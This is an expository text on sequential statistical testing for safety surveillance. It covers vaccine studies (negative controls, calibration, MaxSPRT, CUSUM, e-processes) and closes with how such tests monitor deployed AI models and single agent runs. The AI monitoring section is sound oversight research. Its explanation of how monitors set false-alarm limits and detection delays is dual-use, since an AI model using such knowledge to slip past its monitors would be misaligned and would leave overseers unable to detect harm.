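Schuemie and colleagues used 93 negative controls. They looked for outcomes about as common and severe as suspected vaccine side effects, and clinical experts reviewed the list. Historical and case-control designs tended to overestimate risk and produced signals for many of the negative controls. The self-controlled designs had the least bias.

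To measure power, the researchers also needed examples of true harms. Known vaccine side effects are rare, their exact size is uncertain, and doctors may already be taking steps to prevent them. So the researchers created artificial positive controls by multiplying the estimates for negative controls by 1.5, 2 and 4. This assumes that the bias stays the same as the true risk grows.

After correction for bias, the self-controlled designs were usually the fastest to detect small risks, while the historical comparator did well for a fourfold risk. Detection was slow overall. Schuemie and colleagues had planned to report the time until 80% of positive controls signalled, but almost no method got that far during the study, so they used 50% instead. They later found that they had applied the multipliers twice, so a supposed fourfold risk was really sixteenfold. The error had made detection look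 faster and more reliable than it was. Schuemie, Arshad and colleagues' *Corrigendum* (2022) replaced the figures and stated that the conclusions still held.

### Empirical calibration

Negative controls can also correct a test. Empirical calibration uses them to estimate how large the bias might be, then raises or lowers the threshold to allow for it. Schuemie and colleagues combined the method with the MaxSPRT in 2023:

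1. Choose 50 to 100 negative controls for the vaccine, based on the lack of any evidence for an effect in the literature, side-effect reports and product labels, and on expert review.
2. Estimate the vaccine's relative risk for each control, with the same data and design as for the outcome of interest. The true value is assumed to be 1, so any departure must come from bias or chance.
3. Fit a normal distribution to the biases on the log scale, with mean b and standard deviation s. The fit allows for the random error in each estimate, so s reflects only the variation that chance can't explain.
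4. Simulate surveillance of a harmless vaccine as for the ordinary MaxSPRT, but draw a bias from the fitted distribution and multiply the expected number of new events by its exponential before drawing the event count. A bias of 0.3, for example, multiplies it by 1.35.
5. Compute the LLR from the original expected count, and set the critical value from the simulated maxima as before.
6. Repeat the fit and the simulation at each look, since new data also improve the estimate of the bias.

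In the binomial version, the simulated bias multiplies the odds that an event falls on the exposed side. For example, a bias of 1.5 changes odds of 1 to 2 into odds of 3 to 4.

The effect is easiest to see in a single test. An ordinary test divides the log of the estimated relative risk by its standard error, SE. The calibrated test uses

z = (log estimate − b) / √(s² + SE²)

Suppose the estimated relative risk is 1.5, with a standard error of 0.2 on the log scale. The ordinary z is 2.03, and the one-sided p-value is 0.02. If the negative controls give b = 0.2 and s = 0.2, the calibrated z is 0.73, and the p-value is 0.23. The ordinary MaxSPRT is the special case in which b and s are both zero, meaning that the analyst is certain there is no bias.

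### Results for the H1N1 vaccine

Schuemie and colleagues applied the method to nine months of H1N1 vaccinations from the 2009–2010 season, with the same 93 candidate controls and monthly looks. Their historical comparator was a relatively careful one. It adjusted for age and sex and took its rates from the 28 days after a random doctor's visit in the previous year. For each control, they fitted the bias distribution to all the others, so that no control helped to correct its own result. These are the shares of negative controls that signalled:

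| Correction | Historical comparator | Self-controlled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 28.0% | 4.3% |
| MaxSPRT only | 18.3% | 2.2% |
| Calibration only | 10.8% | 5.4% |
| Both | 5.4% | 4.3% |

For the historical comparator, the percentages correspond to 26 false alarms among the 93 controls with neither method, 17 with the MaxSPRT alone, 10 with calibration alone and 5 with both. In this example, bias caused more false alarms than repeated testing did.

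The self-controlled design stayed near or below 5% throughout, equivalent to between two and five controls. Schuemie and colleagues point out that without the negative controls, they could not have known this design was nearly unbiased.

The exact rates are uncertain, since five signals among 93 controls are compatible with a true rate between about 2% and 12%. Some controls had no cases in the risk window and so gave no estimate. The percentages fit a denominator of 93, which suggests that these controls were counted as not signalling. Controls also averaged only 8.5 cases each in the risk window for the historical comparator. With more cases, the uncorrected rates would probably have been higher.

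### The price in power

The H1N1 analysis had no positive controls, so it couldn't measure how many real harms calibration would miss. In simulations, Schuemie and colleagues found that calibration often increased the number of missed harms when bias was present. Without bias, it made little difference to false alarms or missed harms.

The lost power depends on s, the spread of the biases. The average bias, b, is less of a problem because the analyst can subtract it. More data on the outcome of interest does not reduce s, so s limits how small a risk the test can reliably detect. The next table gives the highest power that a single calibrated test at the 5% level could achieve with unlimited data, calculated by setting SE to zero in the formula for z.

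| Spread of bias, s | RR = 1.2 | RR = 1.5 | RR = 2 | RR = 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 57% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 23% | 65% | 97% | 100% |
| 0.4 | 12% | 26% | 54% | 97% |

This helps explain why the historical comparator did well in the 2022 study only for strong effects. An analyst who wants to detect a 50% increase in risk needs either to use a design whose bias varies little or to accept more false alarms. Schuemie and colleagues say that accepting more false alarms may be necessary for weak effects.

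### Do negative controls share the right bias?

Calibration assumes that the bias for the outcome of interest comes from the same distribution as the biases for the negative controls. Bruised toes and hepatitis C, both negative controls for H1N1, may be poor guides to the bias for a rare nerve disorder.

Schuemie and colleagues accept this limitation and call the assumption "a leap of faith", but reply that the usual alternative, assuming no bias at all, is a bigger leap. Using many controls that share the same vaccine makes the assumption more plausible. They advise against asking experts to guess the bias because, in their experience, people severely underestimate it, especially in their own studies. In earlier work, they left out one control at a time and found that the others predicted its bias reasonably well.

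That check shows only that negative controls resemble one another, not that they resemble the outcome under suspicion, which may have a bias of its own. For example, Jeong and colleagues thought foreign reports might have made Korean doctors record myocarditis more readily, but those reports would not have affected the recording of bruised toes. Calibration is therefore better at correcting for general differences between vaccinated and unvaccinated people than for heightened attention to one diagnosis. An outcome that has been in the news still needs a review of individual cases.

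### A Bayesian alternative

Bu and colleagues, from the same research network (Observational Health Data Sciences and Informatics), propose replacing the MaxSPRT altogether. They object that it requires a complete schedule in advance and has no natural way to correct for bias.

To illustrate the first problem, they simulated 24 monthly looks at a harmless vaccine, with ten expected events between looks. A team that correctly planned for 24 looks had a false-alarm rate of about 4.6%. A team that planned for 12 but kept going reached 6.6%, and one that planned for 36 but ran out of data had a rate of 4.0%, and so gave up some power. These differences are small compared with the effect of bias. Alpha spending also lets a team change the timing of its looks, but not extend surveillance after it has spent all its alpha.

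The Bayesian method starts with a probability distribution for the log relative risk, centred on zero, so harm and no harm start out equally likely. At each look, the analyst updates this distribution with the new data and fits a bias distribution to the negative controls. The analyst then draws many pairs of values, one from each distribution, and subtracts the bias from the log relative risk in each pair. The share of differences above zero is the probability that the vaccine raises the risk. The test signals when this probability passes a chosen threshold, such as 95%.

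Bu and colleagues compared the Bayesian method with the MaxSPRT in six US databases covering more than 360 million patients. They gave the MaxSPRT the exact schedule in advance, which favoured it. For a human papillomavirus vaccine in one insurance database, the MaxSPRT signalled for more than half of the negative controls with the two historical comparators not adjusted for age and sex. The Bayesian method's rate was close to 5% across the designs. In a slide summary of the published study, Bu and colleagues give typical rates of about 27% for the MaxSPRT and 5% for the Bayesian method, but don't specify which data these come from.

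To compare power fairly, the researchers adjusted the Bayesian threshold until both methods had the same false-alarm rate. The Bayesian method then detected more of the artificial harms in most cases, particularly at relative risks of 1.5 and 2, and usually detected them sooner. Its estimates were also more accurate. For negative controls, its 95% intervals contained the true value 95% of the time on average, compared with 68% for the intervals from the ordinary analysis.

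Most of the improvement appears to come from the negative controls, since the Bayesian method without bias correction was only somewhat better than the MaxSPRT. Bu and colleagues did not report a comparison with the calibrated MaxSPRT, which uses the same kind of correction. Their results are good evidence for correcting bias but weaker evidence for replacing the MaxSPRT.

The Bayesian false-alarm rate is also an observed result, not a guarantee. With a very wide starting distribution and no bias correction, waiting for a probability of 95% is almost the same as repeating a one-sided 5% test at every look. The spread of the fitted biases makes the method more cautious, but a design with almost no bias loses most of that protection, and repeated looks can again raise the false-alarm rate.

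Bu and colleagues also tried both methods on Guillain-Barré syndrome after the Shingrix vaccine against shingles. With only six cases, the Bayesian analysis estimated a relative risk of 2.82 and the ordinary analysis 4.85. Neither method signalled, and Bu and colleagues calculated that a significant result would have required at least 20 cases. Gandhi and colleagues cite an early signal of a fivefold risk that did not persist, and suggest that early recipients of a vaccine may be at higher risk than later ones. However, a larger study of Medicare patients, with 44 cases, estimated a relative risk of 2.84 (95% interval 1.53 to 5.27), so the early signal may have exaggerated a real risk. The Bayesian estimate is close to the Medicare one, but its interval ran from 0.43 to 19, so the match could easily be luck.

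## Monitoring with no end date and risks that rise later

A safety team may want to know whether a product has carried extra risk since launch, or whether its risk has changed at some unknown time since then. The MaxSPRT and the group sequential tests can be used to answer the first question. The second arises when a manufacturer changes its production process, ships a bad batch or updates software already in use. Monitoring for such changes has no natural end date, because they can happen in any year.

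### Why a cumulative test notices a change slowly

The MaxSPRT with T = 100 has a critical value of 3.952. If the product has doubled the risk since launch and events arrive exactly at their average rate, c is always 2µ, and the LLR grows by 2 ln 2 − 1, or 0.386, per expected event. The LLR therefore crosses the critical value after about 10 expected events.

Now suppose the product is harmless for the first 20 expected events and doubles the risk from then on. After x more expected events, µ is 20 + x and c is 20 + 2x. The LLR reaches 3.952 when x is about 19, so the same doubling takes almost twice as long to detect, because the 20 ordinary events stay in the total and dilute the excess. If the doubling starts after 50 expected events, the delay is about 26 expected events. If it starts after about 71, surveillance ends before the average path crosses the threshold.

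The delay is longer if, by chance, fewer events than expected occur early on. If only 13 events occurred when 20 were expected, later excess events would first have to make up that deficit, and the delay would be about 28 instead of 19.

### The CUSUM chart

The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, avoids this by discarding old evidence of safety. E. S. Page introduced it in 1954 for inspecting factory output. For Poisson counts it uses the same scores as Wald's test:

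1. Choose the relative risk r that the chart should detect, and start the chart at S = 0.
2. At each look, add ln r for every new event and subtract r − 1 for every new expected event.
3. If S is now below zero, set it to zero.
4. Signal when S reaches a limit h. Otherwise continue, with no end date.

Here are the first six weeks of a chart with r = 2 and 0.5 expected events per week. Each event adds 0.69, and each week subtracts 0.5.

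| Week | New events | S before the reset | S |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | −0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.31 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 1 | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| 6 | 2 | 1.97 | 1.97 |

In Wald's test, the quiet first three weeks would have left the statistic at −0.81, and later events would have had to offset that before counting towards a signal. The reset in step 3 prevents this. In effect, the chart's value is the log likelihood ratio calculated from whichever possible date of change makes the evidence strongest.

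Hospitals use similar charts to monitor surgeons, with a score for each operation. The choice of r matters, as it did for Wald's test. Gomon (2022), in *CGR-CUSUM*, warns that a wrong choice can cause false alarms and long delays. He proposes a chart that estimates the size of the increase from the data, and tried it on records from the Dutch register of joint replacements.

### Average run length and alpha

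A CUSUM that runs indefinitely will eventually raise a false alarm, so its type I error is 100%. Designers instead describe it by its average run length, the mean time until a false alarm if the risk never changes. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) explains that the reciprocal of this average, the false-alarm rate, is how often false alarms occur if the team restarts the chart after each one.

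For a chart with r = 2 and continuous monitoring, the average run length can be calculated exactly from the Poisson process. It is about 2,000 expected events at h = 6.20 and 20,000 at h = 8.49. The higher limit delays detection of a doubled risk by about six expected events.

An average run length and an alpha can't be converted into each other without further information. A test that has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm on the first day, and never raises one after that, has an alpha of 5%. Its average run length is infinite because it has a 95% chance of never raising one. Changing the 5% to 50% would raise the alpha but leave the average run length infinite. In the other direction, an average run length of 2,000 expected events could come from a test with a steady false-alarm rate, or from one that signals immediately half the time and after 4,000 expected events otherwise.

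A CUSUM produces false alarms at a nearly steady rate, so the chance of at least one can be estimated for any period. With an average run length of 2,000 expected events, that chance is about 5% over the first 100 expected events, which matches a MaxSPRT with T = 100. It rises to 39% over 1,000 expected events and 63% over 2,000. *A Note on Online Change Point Detection* describes a compromise that some analysts prefer, which is to limit the chance of a false alarm in any interval of a chosen length.

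The average run length is sensitive to the comparator. If a harmless product has 10% more events than the comparator predicts, the chart with h = 6.20 has an average run length of about 670 expected events instead of 2,000. *Risk-adjusted zero-inflated Poisson CUSUM charts for monitoring influenza surveillance data* reports a similar problem. In simulations, the average run length was as low as 267 observations, instead of the intended 400, when the charts ignored factors that changed the baseline.

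### Lorden's worst-case delay

The delay of a change-detection method depends on when the change comes and on what the data looked like just before it. In 1971 Gary Lorden proposed judging a method by the worst case of both. If the change comes at time ν and the method signals at time N, his measure is

sup over ν of ess sup E[(N − ν)⁺ | data up to ν]

The expectation is the mean delay after the change, given everything observed before it. The "ess sup" takes the worst history of the data, ignoring histories of probability zero, and the outer "sup" takes the worst date for the change. Lorden's problem is to minimise this worst-case delay while keeping the average run length above a chosen value.

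A CUSUM takes longest, on average, to detect a rise in risk if it is at zero when the rise begins, because any higher value is already closer to the threshold. With r = 2, h = 6.20 and a true doubling of risk, the mean delay from zero is about 14 expected events, no matter when the change comes. If the risk rises by only 50%, the mean delay is almost 50 expected events. A MaxSPRT without an end date would have no finite worst-case delay, because a longer quiet period before the rise always produces a longer delay.

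Lorden showed that the CUSUM is approximately optimal by his measure when the average run length is large. According to *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration* (2022), George Moustakides proved in 1986 that it is exactly optimal for any average run length. Both results assume that the analyst knows the distribution of the data before and after the change, which here means knowing r.

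Many statisticians find Lorden's measure too pessimistic. In 1985, Moshe Pollak proposed a milder one, which still uses the worst possible date for the change in risk but averages over the histories in which no alarm has yet occurred. Neither measure suits a risk that soon disappears. If a bad batch is used up in three weeks, a signal in week five may come too late to prevent any injuries, but under both measures it is only a somewhat longer delay.

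### Betting against the null hypothesis

A test of the first question, whether the product has been harmful since launch, can run indefinitely and still keep its overall alpha at 5%. The modern form of such a test is the e-process, which is easiest to understand as a gambler's wealth.

The gambler starts with one unit of money and bets that the product is harmful. Each week she stakes all her wealth at odds that would be fair if the product were harmless. If a harmless product would average half an event a week, one such bet multiplies her wealth by 2^c × e^(−0.5), where c is the number of events that week. A week without events multiplies it by 0.61, one event by 1.21, two by 2.43 and three by 4.85. If the product is harmless, the average factor, weighted by the Poisson probabilities, is exactly 1, so she can't expect to make money. If she becomes rich anyway, that is evidence that the product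 isn't harmless.

Her wealth after any number of weeks is Wald's likelihood ratio for r = 2. *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) notes that a test based on such bets is the same as Wald's test without a lower boundary. More generally, an e-process is any running measure of evidence that is never negative and whose expected value under the null hypothesis is at most 1 at any stopping time. A stopping time is a moment chosen by a rule that uses only the data so far.

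In some settings, a team loses nothing by considering only betting tests. In *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026), Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues study monitors that check whether an autonomous agent's environment still behaves as a model predicts. They prove that, for a broad class of models, any monitor with a valid false-alarm limit can be replaced by a betting monitor that raises the alarm at least as early on every sequence of data.

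### A mixture for unknown relative risks

The gambler still has to choose r. She can avoid this by splitting her initial unit among many bets, one for each possible r, and never moving money between them. Her total wealth is then a weighted average of Wald's likelihood ratios, called a mixture likelihood ratio. If she gives each r above 1 the weight e^(−(r−1)), most of the money goes to moderate risks, and the total is

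M = ∫ from 1 to ∞ of e^(−(r−1)µ) × r^c × e^(−(r−1)) dr

This integral has a simple form. If N is a Poisson variable with mean µ + 1, then

M = P(N ≤ c) / [(µ + 1) × P(N = c)]

which a spreadsheet can calculate. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, give a related mixture for Poisson-like data with a setting that determines the sample size at which it works best.

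The test signals when M reaches 1/α, or 20 for an alpha of 5%. The proof that this keeps the chance of a false alarm at or below 5% has three steps:

1. For each r, the bet is fair if RR = 1. If RR is below 1, it loses money on average. Either way, the expected wealth at the next look is at most the present wealth.
2. The same is true of M, because it is a weighted average of these bets with weights that add up to 1. M starts at 1, so its expected value is at most 1 at any stopping time within a fixed number of looks.
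3. Suppose the analyst stops as soon as M reaches 1/α, or at look n if it hasn't by then. M is never negative, and it is at least 1/α in every history that crossed. Its expected value is therefore at least 1/α times the probability of crossing by look n. Since the expected value is at most 1, that probability is at most α.

The bound doesn't depend on n, so the chance that M ever reaches 1/α is at most α. This is Ville's inequality, published in 1939, which *Catoni-style confidence sequences for heavy-tailed mean estimation* (2022) describes as an extension of Markov's inequality from a single time to an infinite horizon. It holds for every stopping rule. A team that stops because of a newspaper story or a budget cut can raise a false alarm only if M is at least 1/α at that moment. Those cases are included among the ones where M reaches 1/α at some time, so the chance of a false alarm is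 still at most α.

Alpha spending is therefore unnecessary. *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026) points out that the threshold stays the same no matter when or how often the analyst looks at the data.

### The mixture compared with the maximum

The MaxSPRT uses the best-fitting r at each look instead of an average over all r. In betting terms, the gambler chooses her bet after seeing the result, so the bet is no longer fair. The maximized likelihood ratio has an infinite expected value when the product is harmless. Each count c above µ contributes c^c × e^(−c)/c! to the expected value, and these contributions shrink so slowly, roughly as 0.4/√c, that their sum is infinite. Ville's inequality therefore doesn't apply, so the MaxSPRT needs a fixed T and a critical value calculated for that T.

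The earlier example of 13 events against an expected count of 5 gives a maximized likelihood ratio of 83 and a mixture value of 32. With 12 events, these values are 33 and 15. The mixture with a threshold of 20 therefore signals at the 13th event, as does the MaxSPRT with T = 20.

The mixture's threshold amounts to a rising threshold for the LLR. The test signals after about 10 expected events on the average path for a risk that has been doubled since launch, when the LLR is 3.9. Smaller increases in risk take more data to detect and need a higher LLR to signal, about 4.2 after 39 expected events. This slow rise allows the test to continue indefinitely.

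Detecting a raised risk takes more data when r is unknown. *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* estimates the data needed as ln(1/α) divided by the average growth of log wealth. If the risk has doubled, a bet on r = 2 needs 3.00/0.386, or 7.8 expected events, compared with 10 for the mixture.

A test with no end date also gives bias in the comparator unlimited time to cause a false alarm. If a harmless product has 10% more events than the comparator predicts, the average path of the mixture crosses 20 after about 1,200 expected events.

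The test also cannot end by concluding that there is no harm. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) describes this problem at Netflix, where engineers try each new software version on a small share of traffic. If the new version is no worse than the old, such a test has at least a 1 − α chance of running forever. The paper adds a second stopping rule, which ends the test once any remaining difference is too small to matter.

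### Confidence sequences

Such a rule needs an estimate that remains valid under repeated looks. An ordinary 95% confidence interval, like an ordinary significance test, is reliable only at one planned look. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each look, with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value.

To construct a confidence sequence, the analyst tests every possible relative risk instead of just RR = 1. To test RR = 3, for example, she multiplies the expected count by 3 and recalculates M. The sequence consists of the values that no test has yet rejected.

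The estimated relative risk in the Korean myocarditis data was 7.89, with an ordinary one-sided 95% lower limit of about 6.8. The mixture above gives a lower limit of about 6.1, which is about 1.7 times as far below the estimate but would remain valid however many times the analysts had looked at the data. Similarly, Howard and colleagues found that their best intervals for normal-type data stayed less than twice as wide as ordinary ones over five orders of magnitude in sample size.

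A team could stop monitoring once the interval's upper limit fell below a tolerable risk. Computing that limit requires a matching test for lower risks. The conclusion that the risk is tolerable would apply only to the past, since the risk could still rise later.

### E-detectors

An e-process has the same weakness as the MaxSPRT when a risk rises after launch. During a quiet period the gambler loses most of her money, and after the change she has to win it back. E-detectors solve this by giving her new money. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, start a new e-process with one unit at every look and add up the wealth of all of them. If each process uses the same r, the total D follows a simple rule:

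D(new) = L × (D(old) + 1)

where L is the likelihood ratio for the latest batch of data alone. Taking the largest of the processes instead of their sum gives the CUSUM, with L × max(D(old), 1) in place of the formula above.

After m looks, the gambler has put in m units. If the risk never changes, her expected total D at any stopping time is at most the expected number of looks. So if the team signals when D reaches A, the mean number of looks before a false alarm, called the average run length, must be at least A. The team can therefore guarantee an average run length of at least 2,000 looks by setting A to 2,000, without running simulations to find the threshold.

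The same threshold also limits early false alarms. Saha and Ramdas (2026) state in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* that the chance of a false alarm within m looks is at most m/A. With A = 2,000, that chance is at most 5% in the first 100 looks, so here an average run length also comes with an alpha for a fixed period.

The guarantee can be conservative. A CUSUM with r = 2 needs a likelihood ratio of only about 490 for an average run length of 2,000 expected events. That figure holds only for a known Poisson model, but e-detectors also work when the distribution is unknown or drifts. Shin and colleagues applied one to eight seasons of basketball scores, assuming little more than a maximum winning margin of 80 points. It detected the Cleveland Cavaliers' improvement in the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned to the team.

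A team could detect late changes and still keep the chance of ever having a false alarm at 5% if the gambler divided a single unit among all the future starting times. For example, the process that starts at look s could receive 1/(s(s + 1)) units, since these amounts add up to 1. The later processes then start with very little money, so they take longer to signal. With r = 2 and one look per expected event, a process that starts when the risk doubles needs about 24 expected events to signal on its own if the change comes after 20 looks, 31 if it comes after 80, and 44 if it comes after 1,000. Shin and colleagues note that under this stricter limit the delay typically grows with the logarithm of the time of the change.

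Without a known baseline, the stricter limit has a worse effect, because it makes the average detection delay infinite. Saha and Ramdas study tests for any change from an unknown starting rate. Such a test can't rule out that the later, higher rate was the normal one all along, and in that case it must have at least a 95% chance of never raising an alarm. So there is always some chance that it never detects a real change. Instead of the average delay, Saha and Ramdas use a limit on the delay that holds with high probability.

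### The methods on one set of numbers

The next table compares four methods for a risk that doubles, either at launch or after a quiet period. Delays are measured in expected events on the average path. The CUSUM's delay on this path is 16, slightly more than its mean delay of 14. The e-detector uses the mixture above, with one look per expected event.

| Method | False-alarm limit | Doubled since launch | After 20 quiet expected events | After 50 | After 80 |
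| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MaxSPRT, T = 100 | 5% up to 100 expected events | 10 | 19 | 26 | no signal |
| Mixture, threshold 20 | 5% ever | 10 | 20 | 28 | 34 |
| CUSUM, r = 2, h = 6.20 | average run length of 2,000 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Mixture e-detector, threshold 2,000 | average run length of at least 2,000 | 20 | 18 | 18 | 18 |

For a risk present since launch, monitoring with no end date delays detection very little. The mixture detects a doubled risk as fast as the MaxSPRT with T = 100. It detects a relative risk of 1.5 after about 39 expected events instead of 37, and a fourfold risk after 1.7 instead of 1.6. A shorter MaxSPRT with T = 20 detects a doubled risk after 9.4 expected events, which is less than one expected event sooner than the mixture.

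Protecting against later changes means a longer delay in detecting a risk that is present at launch. The CUSUM takes six expected events longer than the MaxSPRT to detect a doubling at launch. If the expected count grows by half an event a week, the delay is 12 weeks, and the product causes about six more injuries among the people under surveillance in that time. The CUSUM is faster if the risk stays at baseline for about 12 expected events, or 24 weeks, before it doubles. The CUSUM results in this table also assume that r is set correctly. The e-detector doesn't need that assumption, but it takes two to four expected events longer than the CUSUM.

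A team worried about both kinds of risk can run the mixture and the CUSUM side by side. Setting the mixture's threshold at 40 halves its chance of a false alarm to 2.5%, but delays its signal from 10 expected events to 12 when the risk has been doubled since launch. The CUSUM would still raise about one false alarm per 2,000 expected events, so the team should decide in advance how to investigate each type of signal.

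## Sequential tests tried on AI systems

Since 2021, researchers have proposed several sequential tests for AI systems, most of them based on betting or confidence sequences. Some repeat the test at each step of one conversation or one agent's task, some at each case in an audit, and some as outputs arrive from a whole deployment. The literature doesn't always separate these. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, for example, list a monitor for single conversations and one for whole deployments together as runtime monitoring. But a 5% limit on false alarms means something different in each case:

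| | Single run | Audit | Deployment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each look adds | The next step or reply | One more test case | New outputs from all users |
| Null hypothesis | This run is safe, or will end correctly | No sizeable group of inputs gets poor results | The rate of harm or error has not risen |
| Meaning of a 5% limit | One good run in 20 may be flagged | One audit in 20 of a sound system may report a failure | A 5% chance of ever having a false alarm |
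| Medical counterpart | The alarm on one patient's heart monitor | A laboratory test of the product | Post-market surveillance |

Counting the flags from a single-run monitor is a poor substitute for surveillance. Suppose a model has 100,000 conversations a day, ten of them harmful, and the monitor flags 5% of the safe ones and 80% of the harmful ones. Each day, the monitor raises about 5,000 false flags and eight correct ones. If the number of harmful conversations doubles, the daily total rises by eight, but it already varies by about 70 from day to day by chance.

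### Whole deployments

*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) sets out the basic test for a deployed model. The test tracks the model's risk, meaning its average loss, such as its error rate. The null hypothesis is that the average risk since release has never exceeded the risk before release by more than a chosen tolerance. Earlier methods signalled any change in the data, even one that did not affect the model's performance.

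The test compares two confidence bounds. A labelled sample from before release gives an upper bound on the original risk, and a confidence sequence gives a lower bound on the risk since release. The test raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus the tolerance. If each bound has at most a 2.5% chance of being wrong, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. The loss must lie between known limits, and the outcomes must be independent, but their distribution may drift. The analyst also needs true labels for at least some outputs, though they can arrive late.

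Uncertainty about the original risk can make the test insensitive. Suppose a model made errors in 5% of 1,000 labelled cases. Hoeffding's inequality, which works for any bounded loss, puts the upper limit on the true error rate at 9.3%, so the test would be unlikely to signal an error rate of 9% even with unlimited data after release. Podkopaev and Ramdas recommend bounds that use the variance, which is low when errors are rare. A normal approximation, for example, lowers the limit to 6.4%.

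The problem is worse for rare harms. Estimating a rate of one in 10,000 with a margin of error of one in 10,000 requires about 184 million labelled cases using Hoeffding's inequality, compared with about 38,000 using the normal approximation. According to *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023), a related method also takes longer, on average, to detect smaller increases in risk.

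#### A few true labels and many synthetic ones

Human labels are expensive, so Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine a few of them with many labels from another model, which acts as a judge. The null hypothesis and the comparison of bounds stay the same, but the estimate of the risk at each step becomes

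risk = η × (judge's rate on unlabelled outputs) + (human rate − η × judge's rate on the same human-labelled outputs)

The weight η determines how much the estimate relies on the judge. Suppose the judge marks 6% of 1,500 unlabelled conversations as harmful. In another 100 conversations, the judge marks 7% as harmful and human reviewers mark 4%. With η = 1, the estimate is 6% + (4% − 7%), or 3%. The human labels correct the judge's bias, so the false-alarm limit holds however poor the judge is, though a poor judge makes the estimate less precise. At every step, the method needs some human labels on outputs that represent current use.

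Zhang and colleagues tried the method on a small language model, Qwen2-VL-2B, answering benchmark questions. At each step, one answer had a human label and 15 had only synthetic labels from a judge model. They introduced harder questions from step 200, and the average error rate since the start passed the tolerated level at step 280. The new method signalled at about step 500, and the test with human labels alone at about step 530. Using the judge therefore saved about 30 human labels but took 7,500 synthetic ones. With the weight adjusted automatically, a better judge led to an earlier signal, on average at step 450 with GPT-4.1 and at step 509 with the weakest judge.

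Zhang and colleagues generally allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, so a 5% limit would mean longer delays. In a separate check with no harmful change and a 15% limit, the false-alarm rate stayed below the limit throughout. They also tested an image classifier whose input gradually became noisier. The average error rate passed the tolerated level at step 600. The combined method signalled at about step 760 and the test with human labels at about step 800, while a method without human labels did not signal during the experiment.

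Like the MaxSPRT, this test is slow to detect late changes because it averages the risk over the whole period since release. If the language model's error rate jumped at step 200 and then stayed constant, the average took 80 steps to pass the tolerance. After the same jump at step 2,000, it would take 800 steps, and the null hypothesis would become false only then. Zhang and colleagues accept this delay because they want to detect lasting deterioration rather than brief lapses.

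The judge also helps less when the harm is rare. Suppose it flags 90% of harmful outputs and 1% of harmless ones, and there are 15 unlabelled outputs for each labelled one. If 10% of outputs are harmful, the best choice of η reduces the variance of the estimate by about 75%. If 0.1% are harmful, the reduction is only 7%, because about 11 in 12 flagged outputs are then harmless.

#### Weighted conformal martingales

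Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, test whether a model's predictions still fit the outcomes as well as they used to. The unweighted version works as follows:

1. After each prediction, wait for the true outcome and score the error, for example as the difference between the two.
2. Calculate p, the share of cases so far whose errors are at least as large. If nothing has changed, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Statisticians call this a conformal p-value.
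3. Bet on the next p. A full bet on large errors multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1.5 − p, so a p of 0.02 multiplies it by 1.48 and a p of 0.9 by 0.6.
4. Signal when the wealth reaches 1/α.

A martingale is the wealth from a series of bets that are fair when nothing has changed. For α = 1%, the test signals a change when this wealth reaches 100 times its starting value. Each case can multiply the wealth by at most 1.5, so a signal takes at least 12 cases.

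This version also raises alarms over harmless changes in who uses the model. Suppose a hospital's model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, begins to see more young adults. Its typical errors may change even if it predicts as well as ever for each age group. WATCH therefore gives more weight to earlier cases that resemble the new patients. Its null hypothesis is that the relation between inputs and outcomes is unchanged and that the weights correctly account for any change in the mix of inputs.

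A second martingale monitors only the inputs and starts the reweighting when they change. If both martingales signal, the inputs have probably changed too much for the weights to correct. If only the main martingale signals, the relation between inputs and outcomes has probably changed, for example because a new infection is unusually severe in children.

Prinster and colleagues compared WATCH with the method of Podkopaev and Ramdas on three public datasets in which the relation between inputs and outcomes changed. The table gives the average detection delay, measured in cases. The tests without an end date had a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm, and the change-detection versions had an average run length of 20,000 cases.

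| Dataset | WATCH, no end date | Podkopaev and Ramdas, no end date | WATCH, change detection | Podkopaev and Ramdas, change detection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bike sharing | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

WATCH was three to five times as fast with no end date, but the change-detection versions were much closer in speed, and there was no real difference on the bike-sharing data. The unweighted martingale was as fast as the weighted one on all three datasets, so the advantage of weighting is avoiding unnecessary signals. When Prinster and colleagues changed only the mix of people in the medical spending data, the model's 90% prediction intervals remained reliable, but the unweighted martingale still signalled, while the weighted one did not.

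WATCH needs the true outcome of every case it tests, which is demanding when the cases are conversations that people must review. A signal also doesn't necessarily mean harm. The test can respond to unusually small errors too, so it may signal because the model has improved.

In the first four versions of their paper, Prinster and colleagues overstated how widely the false-alarm guarantee applies. In the fifth, they added the condition that a new case may depend on which cases came before it, but not on their order. They say this correction does not affect their experiments, which used tables and images, not language models.

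### Single runs

*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) monitors an AI agent while it works on a task. The null hypothesis is that the run will end with a correct answer. After each step, a second model, the verifier, scores the work so far. The test statistic is a likelihood ratio like Wald's: the probability of this sequence of scores among failed runs divided by its probability among successful ones.

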